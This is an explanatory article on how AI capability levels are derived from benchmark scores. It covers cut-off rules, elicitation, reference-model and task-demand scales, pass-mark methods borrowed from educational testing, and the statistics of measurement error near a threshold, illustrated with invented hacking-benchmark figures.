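# How stable are AI capability levels? Cut-offs, test batteries, elicitation and measurement error

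## Benchmark scores, capability levels and what stability means

A capability level is a grade that a developer, outside evaluator or regulator gives an AI model based on what it can do. The grades are ordered, often with names such as High and Critical. When a model reaches a higher grade, its developer takes on further duties, such as tighter security around the model's weights (its trained parameters), limits on who may use it and for what, and in some cases a halt to release. Graders usually start from test scores, but testing is inexact, and the same model can get different grades depending on how it was tested.

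Suppose an evaluator must decide whether a newly trained model has reached the level of hacking skill that requires stronger safeguards. The evaluator picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. This one (the numbers are invented) has 200 exercises, and in each the model must break into a practice machine and recover a hidden string of text. The model solves 116 of them, or 58%. The cut-off, the score at which a model moves from one level to the next, is 60%, so the model stays at the lower level and the developer may release it with ordinary safeguards.

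The 58% depends on several choices the evaluator made. A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator needs a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps. The scaffold may form part of the harness, the software that runs the test. The harness presents the tasks, manages how much of its earlier work the model can see, and records the answers. The evaluator also had to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. With a better prompt and proper hacking tools, the same model might solve 126 exercises, or 63%, which would put it above the cut-off without any change to its weights. A careful evaluator would also want more than one kind of exercise. A test battery is several benchmarks that an evaluator uses together,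 but their scores may disagree.

Real assessments are more elaborate. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers often begin with cheap automated benchmarks. If those leave doubt, they move to tests of particular skills that experts think stand between an attacker and serious harm, and then to simulations in which novices attempt part of an attack with and without the model. Experts interpret the results. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it is describing its own members' practice.

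### Why a continuous score becomes a grade

Dividing a scale into grades loses information. If the cut-off is 60%, a model scoring 61% is treated the same as one scoring 95% but differently from one scoring 59%. Developers and regulators accept this loss because most of the decisions that follow are yes-or-no, such as whether to release a model this month.

Other industries do the same with risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that one threshold makes two tiers and two make three. Its examples include the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators must usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

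Setting thresholds before testing also gives developers time to prepare. Safeguards against biological weapons or serious cyberattacks may take a lot of money and lead time, so a developer that sees the test result before deciding what result would be worrying may not have them ready. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds an argument from accountability, that safety decisions may become more ad hoc without thresholds fixed in advance. People who want to release a model can find a reason to draw the line just above its score. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that setting limits on risk would help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable.

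The resulting arrangement has an "if-then" form, which the Frontier Model Forum describes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must consider whether its safeguards make deployment or further training acceptable. Capability levels belong to the "if" step, which concerns the model alone, so an error there can mean that nobody assesses the model together with its safeguards.

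### Why frameworks use capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will identify and manage severe risks from its most advanced models. Such a framework needs thresholds defined in terms of some quantity, and the Forum's issue brief compares the options.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest to measure. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers build capable models with less of it, so a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model and include large harmless ones. The Forum would use compute as a first filter at best.

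A risk threshold directly specifies what probability of a given harm is too high. In US aviation, for example, the probability of failures that prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation regulators have long accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, but nobody has the equivalent for frontier AI.

Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of capability, often described in words, at which a framework or law requires some response. Koessler and colleagues describe a chain in which training compute is a proxy for capabilities and capabilities are a proxy for risk. Quantities further along the chain are more relevant but harder to measure. According to the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief, capability thresholds had become the most common kind by February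 2025 because they are more directly linked to harm than compute and easier to measure than risk. A newer alternative, the outcome-based threshold, starts from a catastrophe and depends on whether the model would uniquely enable some route to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) again put capability thresholds first, this time for cyber risk.

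An outside count, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), supports this. It lists capability thresholds in 9 of the 12 policies that developers had published by December 2025, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. METR, a research organisation, is not a wholly detached observer either, because it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its paper counts Meta among the nine, while the Forum classes Meta's cyber thresholds as outcome-based, which suggests that the boundary between the two kinds of threshold is not sharply defined.

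Lawmakers and regulators have also adopted capability levels. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

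Capability thresholds leave out how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared, all of which also affect risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. Capability is easier to measure than risk, but it is still hard to measure against a typical threshold, which is a sentence about giving a novice "meaningful" help. The 60% in the example is only a number someone chose to represent a sentence like that.

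### Missed capabilities and false alarms

An evaluator who compares a model with a cut-off can misclassify it in two ways. The evaluator can miss a capability by assigning the lower level to a model that can do the dangerous thing, or raise a false alarm by assigning the higher level to a model that cannot. If 63% is the fairer measure of the model in the example, the evaluator who stopped at 58% missed a capability.

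A miss and a false alarm differ in how much harm they do and how far it can be undone. After a miss, the developer releases a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards. The harms that frameworks cover are severe and may be instantaneous or irreversible, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. After a false alarm, the developer delays a release, pays for safeguards it did not need and turns away legitimate users. In cybersecurity those users include defenders, because finding a vulnerability takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or patch it. Most of this can be undone once somebody tests again. The public bears most of the harm from a miss, while a false alarm mostly affects the developer and its customers, which creates a conflict of interest when the developer evaluates its own model.

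Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the model has the capability. Let *M* be the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Assigning the lower level has an expected loss of *pM*, and assigning the higher one has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. The higher level therefore has the smaller expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

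The Frontier Model Forum accepts the asymmetry and notes that developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment, because a missed capability "carries greater consequences than conducting additional testing". Caution is easy to justify in that case, since more testing is about the mildest consequence of a false alarm. If crossing the threshold delays a product's release by months, *F* is much larger and the case for caution needs more support. The Forum's report on risk taxonomy and thresholds accordingly lists both premature investment in safeguards and late protection among the things to avoid.

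A guard band builds the asymmetry into a decision by adding a margin to the cut-off so that measurement error rarely causes the worse mistake. A decision rule can also change what the evidence has to show. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra had them.

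### Stability, validity and real change

A capability level is stable if it stays the same when the measurement varies but the model does not. In the example, a swing in the score from 58% to 63% crosses the cut-off and changes the level, whereas a swing from 30% to 35% does not. Stability therefore depends on the model, the cut-off and the testing procedure together, and can't be determined from a benchmark alone. The Forum relies on this when it allows lighter testing for models that seem so far from any threshold that even a large measurement error would not bring them near it.

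Classification consistency measures stability as the probability that two equivalent measurements of one model assign it the same level. If an evaluator ran 100 pairs of equivalent tests and 80 pairs agreed, the estimate would be 0.80. Two runs on different exercises of the same kind and difficulty are equivalent, but a run with hacking tools is not equivalent to one without them. If those two runs disagree, the level depends on whether the model gets the tools, and someone has to justify that choice. For misuse risks, the Forum suggests basing the choice on the effort and techniques that a relevant attacker could realistically bring.

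If two measurements of one model give different levels, at least one of them is wrong. Two measurements that agree may also be wrong, because the test may lack validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. A multiple-choice quiz on virology could put a model at the same level every time and reveal little about whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work. Exercises like those in the example give the model an explicit objective, which a real attacker may lack, and the model may have seen published solutions during training. Repeating the test would not expose either fault, since both are present every time. Conversely, a simulated attack with a few human participants may closely resemble a real one but give very different results from one trial to the next. The Forum concedes that benchmark validity often gets too little scrutiny.

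A level can also change because further training has produced a different model, in which case a new grade may be correct. In practice it is harder to say whether two versions count as the same model, since developers sometimes test a snapshot from partway through training and release a later version. In 2025 the Forum judged that methods for checking whether two such versions are close enough were not yet reliable.

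A harder case is when the weights stay the same but the tools around them improve. Users find better prompts and scaffolds after a release, and a model that failed a test at launch may pass it some months later. Whether the model's level has changed depends on what the level describes. If it describes the weights alone, the first test underestimated them, but if it also covers the tools attackers have at the time, the model has moved up. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes industry thresholds because they often leave unclear whether they refer to a model's raw capability or to that capability combined with its surroundings, including the user's expertise.

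Many thresholds concern what a model adds to the resources people already have, and that baseline can also change. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that Anthropic compared models, before safeguards, with a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared them with the tools available at the time of assessment. If the baseline changes, a model can drop to a lower level because its competitors have caught up, even though its weights and test score are the same.

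Five things can shift the level even when the model and the yardstick are fixed. The first is the cut-off rule, which might, for instance, require either the average run or the best run to reach 60%. The second is random error, because a model may answer differently from one run to the next, and 200 exercises are only a sample of those an evaluator might have set. The third is the test battery. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, but finds it unclear which combination would. The fourth is the analysis, because two statistical models can produce different estimates from the same record of successes and failures. The fifth is elicitation, including the scaffold, the harness and the compute budget. Developers have no standard method for it, which makes their results hard to compare, and METR found an intention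 to elicit a model's full capabilities in only 7 of the 12 policies.

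## Rules that turn scores into levels

Published proposals contain four main kinds of cut-off rule. An evaluator can compare a model's benchmark score with a fixed number, as in the example of the 200 hacking exercises. The evaluator can also read a difficulty level off a curve of success rates, compare the model with a chosen reference model, or place it on a scale that rates what each task demands. These rules rest on different assumptions and can assign the same model to different levels.

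### A fixed score

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. The developer fills in two sets of threshold scores. The general capability threshold uses benchmarks of broad ability, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The pre-hazard thresholds use easy-to-run tests related to a particular danger, such as answering questions about laboratory protocols or finding software vulnerabilities.

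A model counts as pre-frontier only if it scores below every threshold in both sets and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Otherwise the developer must run more intensive tests and match its safeguards to the results. A score above a threshold means that the less intensive tests can no longer rule out danger, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous. For this reason METR wants the thresholds to be deliberately low. Those for general capability should be below the scores of the best models of early 2024, and those for the hazards should be well below the scores of both human experts and reference models.

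The template leaves the cut-offs blank and gives only reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its GPT-4o 57.4%. A cautious developer might set the cut-off at 45%, but the template gives no reason to choose 45% over 40% or 50%.

The rule is safe only if the benchmark measures an ability that a dangerous model must have. If a model could help someone make a weapon while failing questions about protocols, its low score would be falsely reassuring. The developer also has to use the same test method that produced the reference scores. Both ProtocolQA figures for OpenAI's models are based on the consensus of 32 answers to each question. A developer that derives a threshold from those figures but gives its own model one attempt per question will probably underestimate that model.

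Requiring a low score on every benchmark before placing a model behind the frontier guards against underrating models with uneven abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini answered only 7.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 39.0% for GPT-4o, although o1-mini is much better at mathematics. A developer who relied on SimpleQA alone would have placed o1-mini far behind the frontier.

METR suggests that developers with more capable models publish two numbers for each hazard. The first is an early warning threshold, a score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The second is a hazardous capability indicator, the developer's best estimate of what a model would score if it had that capability. The gap between them acts as a guard band. Suppose the 60% in the hacking example were the indicator and the early warning threshold were 45%. A model that scored 58%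 would then need further testing before anyone could assign it the lower level.

### A difficulty level from a success curve

An overall score depends on how many easy tasks a benchmark contains. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a method that avoids this by measuring success separately at each difficulty level. Evaluators assign each task a difficulty level, run the model on each task several times, and calculate the percentage of successful attempts at each level. They then plot these percentages against difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

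Suppose a model produces these results (the numbers are invented):

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 90% | 65% | 30% | 12% | 3% |

With a 10% bar, the success rate drops 9 points between difficulties 5 and 6 and reaches 10% after the first 2. If the curve is a straight line between the two results, the level is 5 + 2/9, or about 5.2. With a 50% bar, the rate has to drop 15 of the 35 points between difficulties 3 and 4, so the level is 3 + 15/35, or about 3.4. With an 80% bar, the level is 2 + 10/25, or 2.4.

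The same results therefore put the model at level 5.2, 3.4 or 2.4, depending on the bar. If a framework required stronger safeguards from level 4 upwards, the choice of bar would determine whether the model needed them. METR also reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success, using task length as a proxy for difficulty.

A low required success rate makes sense when an attacker can try many times and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. A higher requirement suits attacks in which one mistake exposes the attacker. But a 10% success rate over ten runs on each of ten tasks might mean that the model solved one task every time and the others never, or that it solved every task once. Further attempts help the attacker only in the second case. An evaluator who justifies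 a low requirement by repeated attempts should therefore look at the results for each task as well as the pooled rate.

The bar also affects how precise the level is. The example curve is shallower around 10% than around 50%, so an error of one percentage point in the success rate moves the level by about 0.11 at the 10% bar but only 0.03 at the 50% bar. If the model had succeeded in 8% of attempts at difficulty 5 instead of 12%, its level at the 10% bar would have fallen from 5.2 to 4.9. A developer worried about rare successes therefore needs a low bar, where the level is least certain.

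Irregular does not specify how to interpolate between measured points. A straight line is the simplest option. A line that is straight in log-odds, the scale on which statisticians usually model success rates, gives 5.1, 3.4 and 2.5 for the three bars. The choice of line affects the result much less than the choice of bar.

The difficulty labels matter more. The calculation works only if the model finds level 5 tasks harder than level 4 tasks, and the decimal places are meaningful only if the steps between levels are roughly equal. An evaluator who labelled a batch of easy tasks as difficulty 6 would raise every model's level. The curve also has to cross the bar within the range of difficulties tested. If a model still succeeds in 20% of attempts at the highest difficulty, 6, a 10% bar shows only that its level is above 6.

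Irregular separates this measurement from threat modelling, which establishes what level of capability would be dangerous. Several combinations of skills may each make the same kind of attack possible, and a model poses the risk if it meets the requirements of any one of them. A model that can only write convincing phishing messages would not be able to attack a large company's network by itself, but it would be much closer if it also had even a basic ability to exploit software and move between machines. A level of 5.2 in one skill therefore can't be translated into a level of risk until someone has worked out which combinations make an attack possible.

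### A cut relative to a reference model

The EU AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators may also assess these capabilities with benchmarks. Because the definition is relative, a natural way to apply it is to compare each new model with an existing one.

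Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, set out such a rule. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The authority chooses a set of varied benchmarks that are public, affordable and not saturated. A benchmark counts as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling.
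2. It collects the scores of many models on all of these benchmarks and puts each benchmark on a common scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the spread.
3. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. The study treats this sum as a measure of general capability.
4. It chooses a reference model. Any model whose weighted sum is at least as high as that of the reference model has high-impact capabilities.

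In the worked example, the researchers used 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA-Diamond, which contains very difficult science questions, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval. The analysis gave each benchmark a weight. The table applies the weights to GPT-4o, the illustrative reference model, with its scores written as fractions between 0 and 1:

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's score | Weight × score |
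|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The four products add up to 6.23. Subtracting a constant of 5.25, which is the same for every model, leaves GPT-4o with 0.98, or 0.99 with the exact weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that cut-off. Mistral Large just missed it with 0.94. A GPQA-Diamond score 1.6 percentage points higher would have brought it up to the cut-off.

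The weighted sum captured 69% of the variation in the scores. It ignores the other 31%, which consists of differences between models such as being better at mathematics than at programming. The benchmarks had almost equal influence once they were on a common scale, and Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that a simple average would probably give much the same results. They offer a simple-average version for authorities that want an easier rule to explain. Composite indices of AI capability likewise reduce many benchmarks to one number.

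The study suggests testing in stages to limit costs. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The next stage screens out models below 40% on GPQA-Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5. Read literally, this rule excludes only models that fall short on both, so Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 35.9% and 45.2%, would pass. If one low score were enough, it would be screened out. The study describes the cut-offs as illustrative.

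Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how robust the ranking was by adding random noise to the scores and removing benchmarks and models. They measured the effect with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Removing any one of the four benchmarks left tau between 0.91 and 0.93. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

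That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because tau counts every change in the ranking equally, while a model's level depends only on whether it ranks above or below the reference model. A tau of 0.913 among 33 models means that 23 of the 528 possible pairs changed order. If all 23 were pairs of weak models, no level would change, but a single swap with the reference model is enough to change one. In the study's own data, leaving out HumanEval while keeping the published weights moves Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o and gives it high-impact status. Leaving out MATH level 5 instead moves Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B below GPT-4o, and it loses that status.

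The rule also requires sound measurements of every model. In the worked example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens (the units of text that it may produce) before it gave an answer. The paper describes the example as a proof of concept with known failures. To avoid such results in practice, it recommends that the regulator specify exactly how developers run each test. If the regulator gets a much better score with the methods that the developer claims to have used, the regulator's score should take precedence.

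The authority chooses the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds, and this choice affects the result more than the weights do. Nine of the 33 models met the cut-off with GPT-4o as the reference, but only two would have with o1-preview. By July 2025 the paper already described GPT-4o as out of date for this purpose and named OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic.

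For the same reason, they recommend revising the benchmarks, cut-offs and test instructions every six months. At each revision, the new cut-off should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the others. The authority therefore needs some idea of which models are in the advanced group before it can calculate the cut-off. After a revision, a model may lose its high-impact status without becoming less capable. This suits a law concerned with the frontier, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether a model can help with a cyberattack, because an old attack can still do harm when newer models can carry out better ones.

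### Annotated task demands

Another approach defines the scale by what tasks require, without reference to other models. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make a task harder, namely how unusual it is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand).

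The levels are meant to reflect how many people could do the task. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a task at level l, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. For knowledge, the levels correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

To measure a model's ability on a scale, an evaluator first has a language model (GPT-4o in the published work) rate each task on all 18 scales, using written descriptions and examples. The evaluator then runs the model being tested on the tasks. For each level of the scale, the evaluator keeps only the tasks on which no other demand is higher, so that failures are more likely to come from the demand being measured. The evaluator fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. This resembles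 Irregular's method with a 50% bar, except that every task has a rating on several published scales.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, gives an example. On nearly 3,800 tasks in which knowledge of natural science was the main demand, Llama-3.1-405B had an accuracy of 62% and an ability of 4.3. If an evaluator repeated the 699 tasks at level 5 until there were 500 copies of each, accuracy would fall below 40%. Ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at level 5 would not change. The model would therefore drop below a cut-off of 50% accuracy but stay above a cut-off at level 4. Adding new tasks with the same rating, instead of copies, could change the ability if the model's success rate on them differed from its rate on the old ones.

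The ratings seem fairly consistent. Five people rated 900 examples, three to each example, and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good. But all five raters co-wrote the paper, so the result is weaker evidence of whether outsiders would use the scales in the same way. Better evidence comes from a statistical model that Zhou and colleagues trained to predict from the ratings whether an AI model would solve a task. It scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of tasks, 0.81 on kinds it had not seen, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

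The link to human populations is weaker. Nobody has tested the tasks on samples as large as the definition implies, and the researchers leave proper calibration to future work. There are also few good tasks at level 5 and above, so estimates of ability beyond level 5 depend on extending the fitted curve.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), also written for the JRC, applies ADeLe to another question from the AI Act, whether a model counts as general-purpose and so falls under a first set of duties. The study uses four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. An authority could average a model's abilities in these areas and compare the average with a cut-off, or require a minimum level in some number of them.

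The position of the cut-off has a large effect on how many models reach a level. Of the 15 models in the study, eight average at least 3.5, four reach 4.0, and only o1 reaches 4.5. The type of average matters much less. GPT-4o scores 3.90 with the arithmetic mean and 3.84 with the harmonic mean, which penalises a weakness in one area more heavily.

Burden and colleagues write that a cut-off of 4.0 seems to capture models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, though they do not recommend a cut-off. GPT-4o's average is 3.90, so it would fall just short. The framework describes a level 3 task as one that about one person in 1,000 can solve, whereas Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb gives one in 100. This difference is a whole level, more than the distance between a cut-off that eight models meet and one that four meet.

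Burden and colleagues suggest testing human volunteers on a few hundred tasks per area to settle what the levels mean. This would be practical for the lower levels, but confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a task would take about 100,000 participants. For the upper levels, they propose extrapolating from easier tasks or recruiting experts. Researchers would also have to decide whose performance counts, since a chemistry question that most of the public can't answer may be easy for graduates.

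### How educational testing sets pass marks

Examination boards have developed formal methods for deciding what score is good enough. In the Angoff method, a panel of judges first agrees on what a borderline candidate is like, meaning someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates, for every question, the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and then average across all questions to get the pass mark, according to ExamDeveloper's *Angoff Method*, a help page from a maker of examination software.

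In the hacking example, the borderline candidate would be a model only just able to give an attacker meaningful help. Suppose the judges think it would solve 85% of the 80 easy exercises, 55% of the 70 medium ones and 27% of the 50 hard ones. That makes 68 + 38.5 + 13.5 = 120 exercises out of 200, so the cut-off would be 60%. If another panel agreed about the easy exercises but estimated 45% for the medium ones and 20% for the hard ones, the cut-off would be about 55%, and the model that scored 58% would be at the higher level.

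In the bookmark method, the organisers arrange the questions in order of difficulty, using results from earlier candidates. Each judge places a marker where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly falls below a set probability, often two in three. Item response theory, which estimates candidates' ability and the difficulty of questions together, converts the marked question into a score. The set probability works much like Irregular's success bar. In the simplest item response model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. Log-odds are 0.69 for a two-in-three chance and 0 for an even chance, so if a board changed the set probability from two in three to one in two and the judges left their markers where they were, the cut-off would drop by 0.69 units of ability. Judges ought to move their markers to compensate, but they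 may not move them far enough.

Judges on the same panel often disagree, so boards usually hold several rounds in which judges see each other's estimates or data on how candidates performed. Research on the US National Assessment of Educational Progress suggests that errors in individual judges' estimates can have a large effect on the share of students above a cut-off, and that these errors matter more in the early rounds. The amount of disagreement varies from exam to exam. If, for example, five judges independently arrive at pass marks of 52%, 56%, 60%, 64% and 68%, the panel's average is 60% with a standard error of about 2.8 points. The averages of two such panels would typically differ by about 4 points. Discussion reduces the spread within a panel, but a second panel might still settle on a different pass mark.

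No panel seems to have used the Angoff or bookmark method in published work to set a capability cut-off on an AI benchmark. Researchers in medical education have done the reverse, testing language models as judges for student exams. The closest equivalent in AI policy is METR's hazardous capability indicator, which involves estimating what a model would score if it had a dangerous capability. Angoff judges answer a similar question. ADeLe also rates tasks one by one, but its ratings come from GPT-4o and cover only how demanding each task is, not how much ability is enough.

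These methods would be harder to use for AI. Teachers who act as judges have seen many borderline students, but nobody has seen many models that are only just able to help with a serious attack. AI models can also fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones, so a judge's sense of what a weak student would get wrong may not transfer. An evaluator could order the tasks by earlier models' results and use the bookmark method, but the order might change with the next kind of model. Even so, an Angoff exercise would require a developer to write down, task by task, what a borderline dangerous model could do, and outsiders could then dispute particular estimates instead of an unexplained 60% cut-off.

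### Is every cut-off arbitrary?

The four proposals give some support to the view that any cut-off is arbitrary. METR's template leaves blanks for others to fill in, Irregular offers 10% only as an example, Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their choice of GPT-4o as arbitrary, and Burden and colleagues leave the numerical threshold to policymakers. But a cut-off can depend on a choice without being arbitrary, if there are reasons for the choice and evidence about its consequences.

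Suppose evaluators tested many models both on the 200 exercises and in realistic trials with novice attackers. In the trials, again using invented numbers, 2% of models that scored around 40% on the exercises gave attackers real help, as did 10% of those around 50%, 35% of those around 60% and 80% of those around 70%. If a missed capability is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% probability of real help is enough for the higher level, so the cut-off should be a score of 50%. If the two errors are equally bad, the higher level requires a 50% probability, and the cut-off rises to about 63%.

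The nine-to-one ratio in this example is a value judgement that depends on how much harm people will accept and who bears it. No test of a model can determine it, although how scores relate to real help is a factual question. Someone who objects to the 50% cut-off therefore has to argue either that the trials were misleading or that the losses are different, and different people are qualified to judge each argument. Evaluators do not yet seem to have a curve relating scores to real help for severe risks, since producing one would take expensive trials on many models. Current benchmark cut-offs are therefore less well founded than they need to be, though the weakness lies more in the evidence than in the idea of a cut-off.

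Some parts of a rule depend on both facts and values. A 10% success bar depends on how many attempts an attacker could make before someone noticed, which security researchers can study, and on what chance of a successful attack is low enough to ignore. The choice of a reference model also involves both. Benchmarks can show which models are close to the frontier, but how many of them should be subject to extra duties is a political decision.

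Other assumptions can already be tested. A single model that scored below a pre-hazard threshold but still helped novices complete the dangerous task would refute the claim that the benchmark measures a prerequisite. Difficulty labels should predict failures on tasks that the evaluator has not used before, and the ADeLe ratings have passed a test of this kind. If a second panel of judges sets a very different pass mark, the first panel's mark depended on which judges were chosen.

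A cut-off can also conflict with widely agreed cases. A recital in the AI Act treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data with self-supervision at scale, as showing significant generality. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters but averages 3.73 on the scale that Burden and colleagues use, so a cut-off of 4.0 would exclude a model that the recital appears to include. Either the cut-off is too high or the recital is too broad, and the authority would have to say which before applying the rule.

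## Measurement error near a cut-off

Even when a cut-off is well chosen, an evaluator compares it with a measured score that would have been slightly different with other exercises or on another day. A short calculation gives the size of this error and the chance that it changes a model's level.

### The standard error of a success rate

Let *p* be the probability that a model solves an exercise drawn at random from all those the evaluator might have set. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the average result is *p*. The variance of one result, meaning its average squared distance from *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*).

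If the results of *n* exercises are independent, their variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number of successes by *n* gives the success rate and divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error (SE) is the square root of that:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95% of measured rates lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many exercises.

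For the model that solved 116 of the 200 hacking exercises, the score is 58%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 51% to 65%, and the 60% cut-off is well inside it.

The formula is old, but AI developers were slow to apply it to benchmarks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic noted that most question-and-answer tests still came without error bars, and recommended printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. The paper treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, which lets an evaluator draw conclusions about a skill beyond the particular questions asked. However, test designers seldom draw their questions at random, so the real error can be larger than the formula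 gives.

### A model just above the cut-off

Suppose a model's true success rate is 62% and the cut-off for the higher level is 60%, so the higher level is correct. With 200 independent exercises, the standard error is 3.4 points, which puts the cut-off 0.58 standard errors below the true rate. If scores follow a bell curve, the model will score below the cut-off in 28% of tests, and the evaluator will miss the capability. An exact calculation with whole exercises gives about a quarter.

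Suppose two evaluators each test the model on their own set of 200 exercises. Both assign the higher level with probability 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.52, and both assign the lower one with probability 0.28 × 0.28, or 0.08. They therefore agree about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if each tossed a coin to choose the level. This rate of agreement is the test's classification consistency for this model.

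With 2,000 exercises, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, the miss rate falls to about 3%, and the evaluators agree about 94% of the time. Most models need far fewer exercises. To keep the miss rate at 5%, an evaluator needs about 1,600 exercises for a model with a true rate of 62%, about 250 for one at 65%, and fewer than 60 for one at 70%. The required number grows with the inverse square of the distance from the cut-off. No test is long enough for every model, because a model with a true rate of exactly 60% has an even chance of being assigned either level, however many exercises it attempts.

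### Repeated runs and related exercises

An evaluator who has only 200 exercises could run each of them several times. Miller splits the variance of a score into differences between questions and randomness in the model's answers to the same question. Running every question *K* times shrinks only the randomness:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions / *K*) / *n*

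In his example, the model's success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

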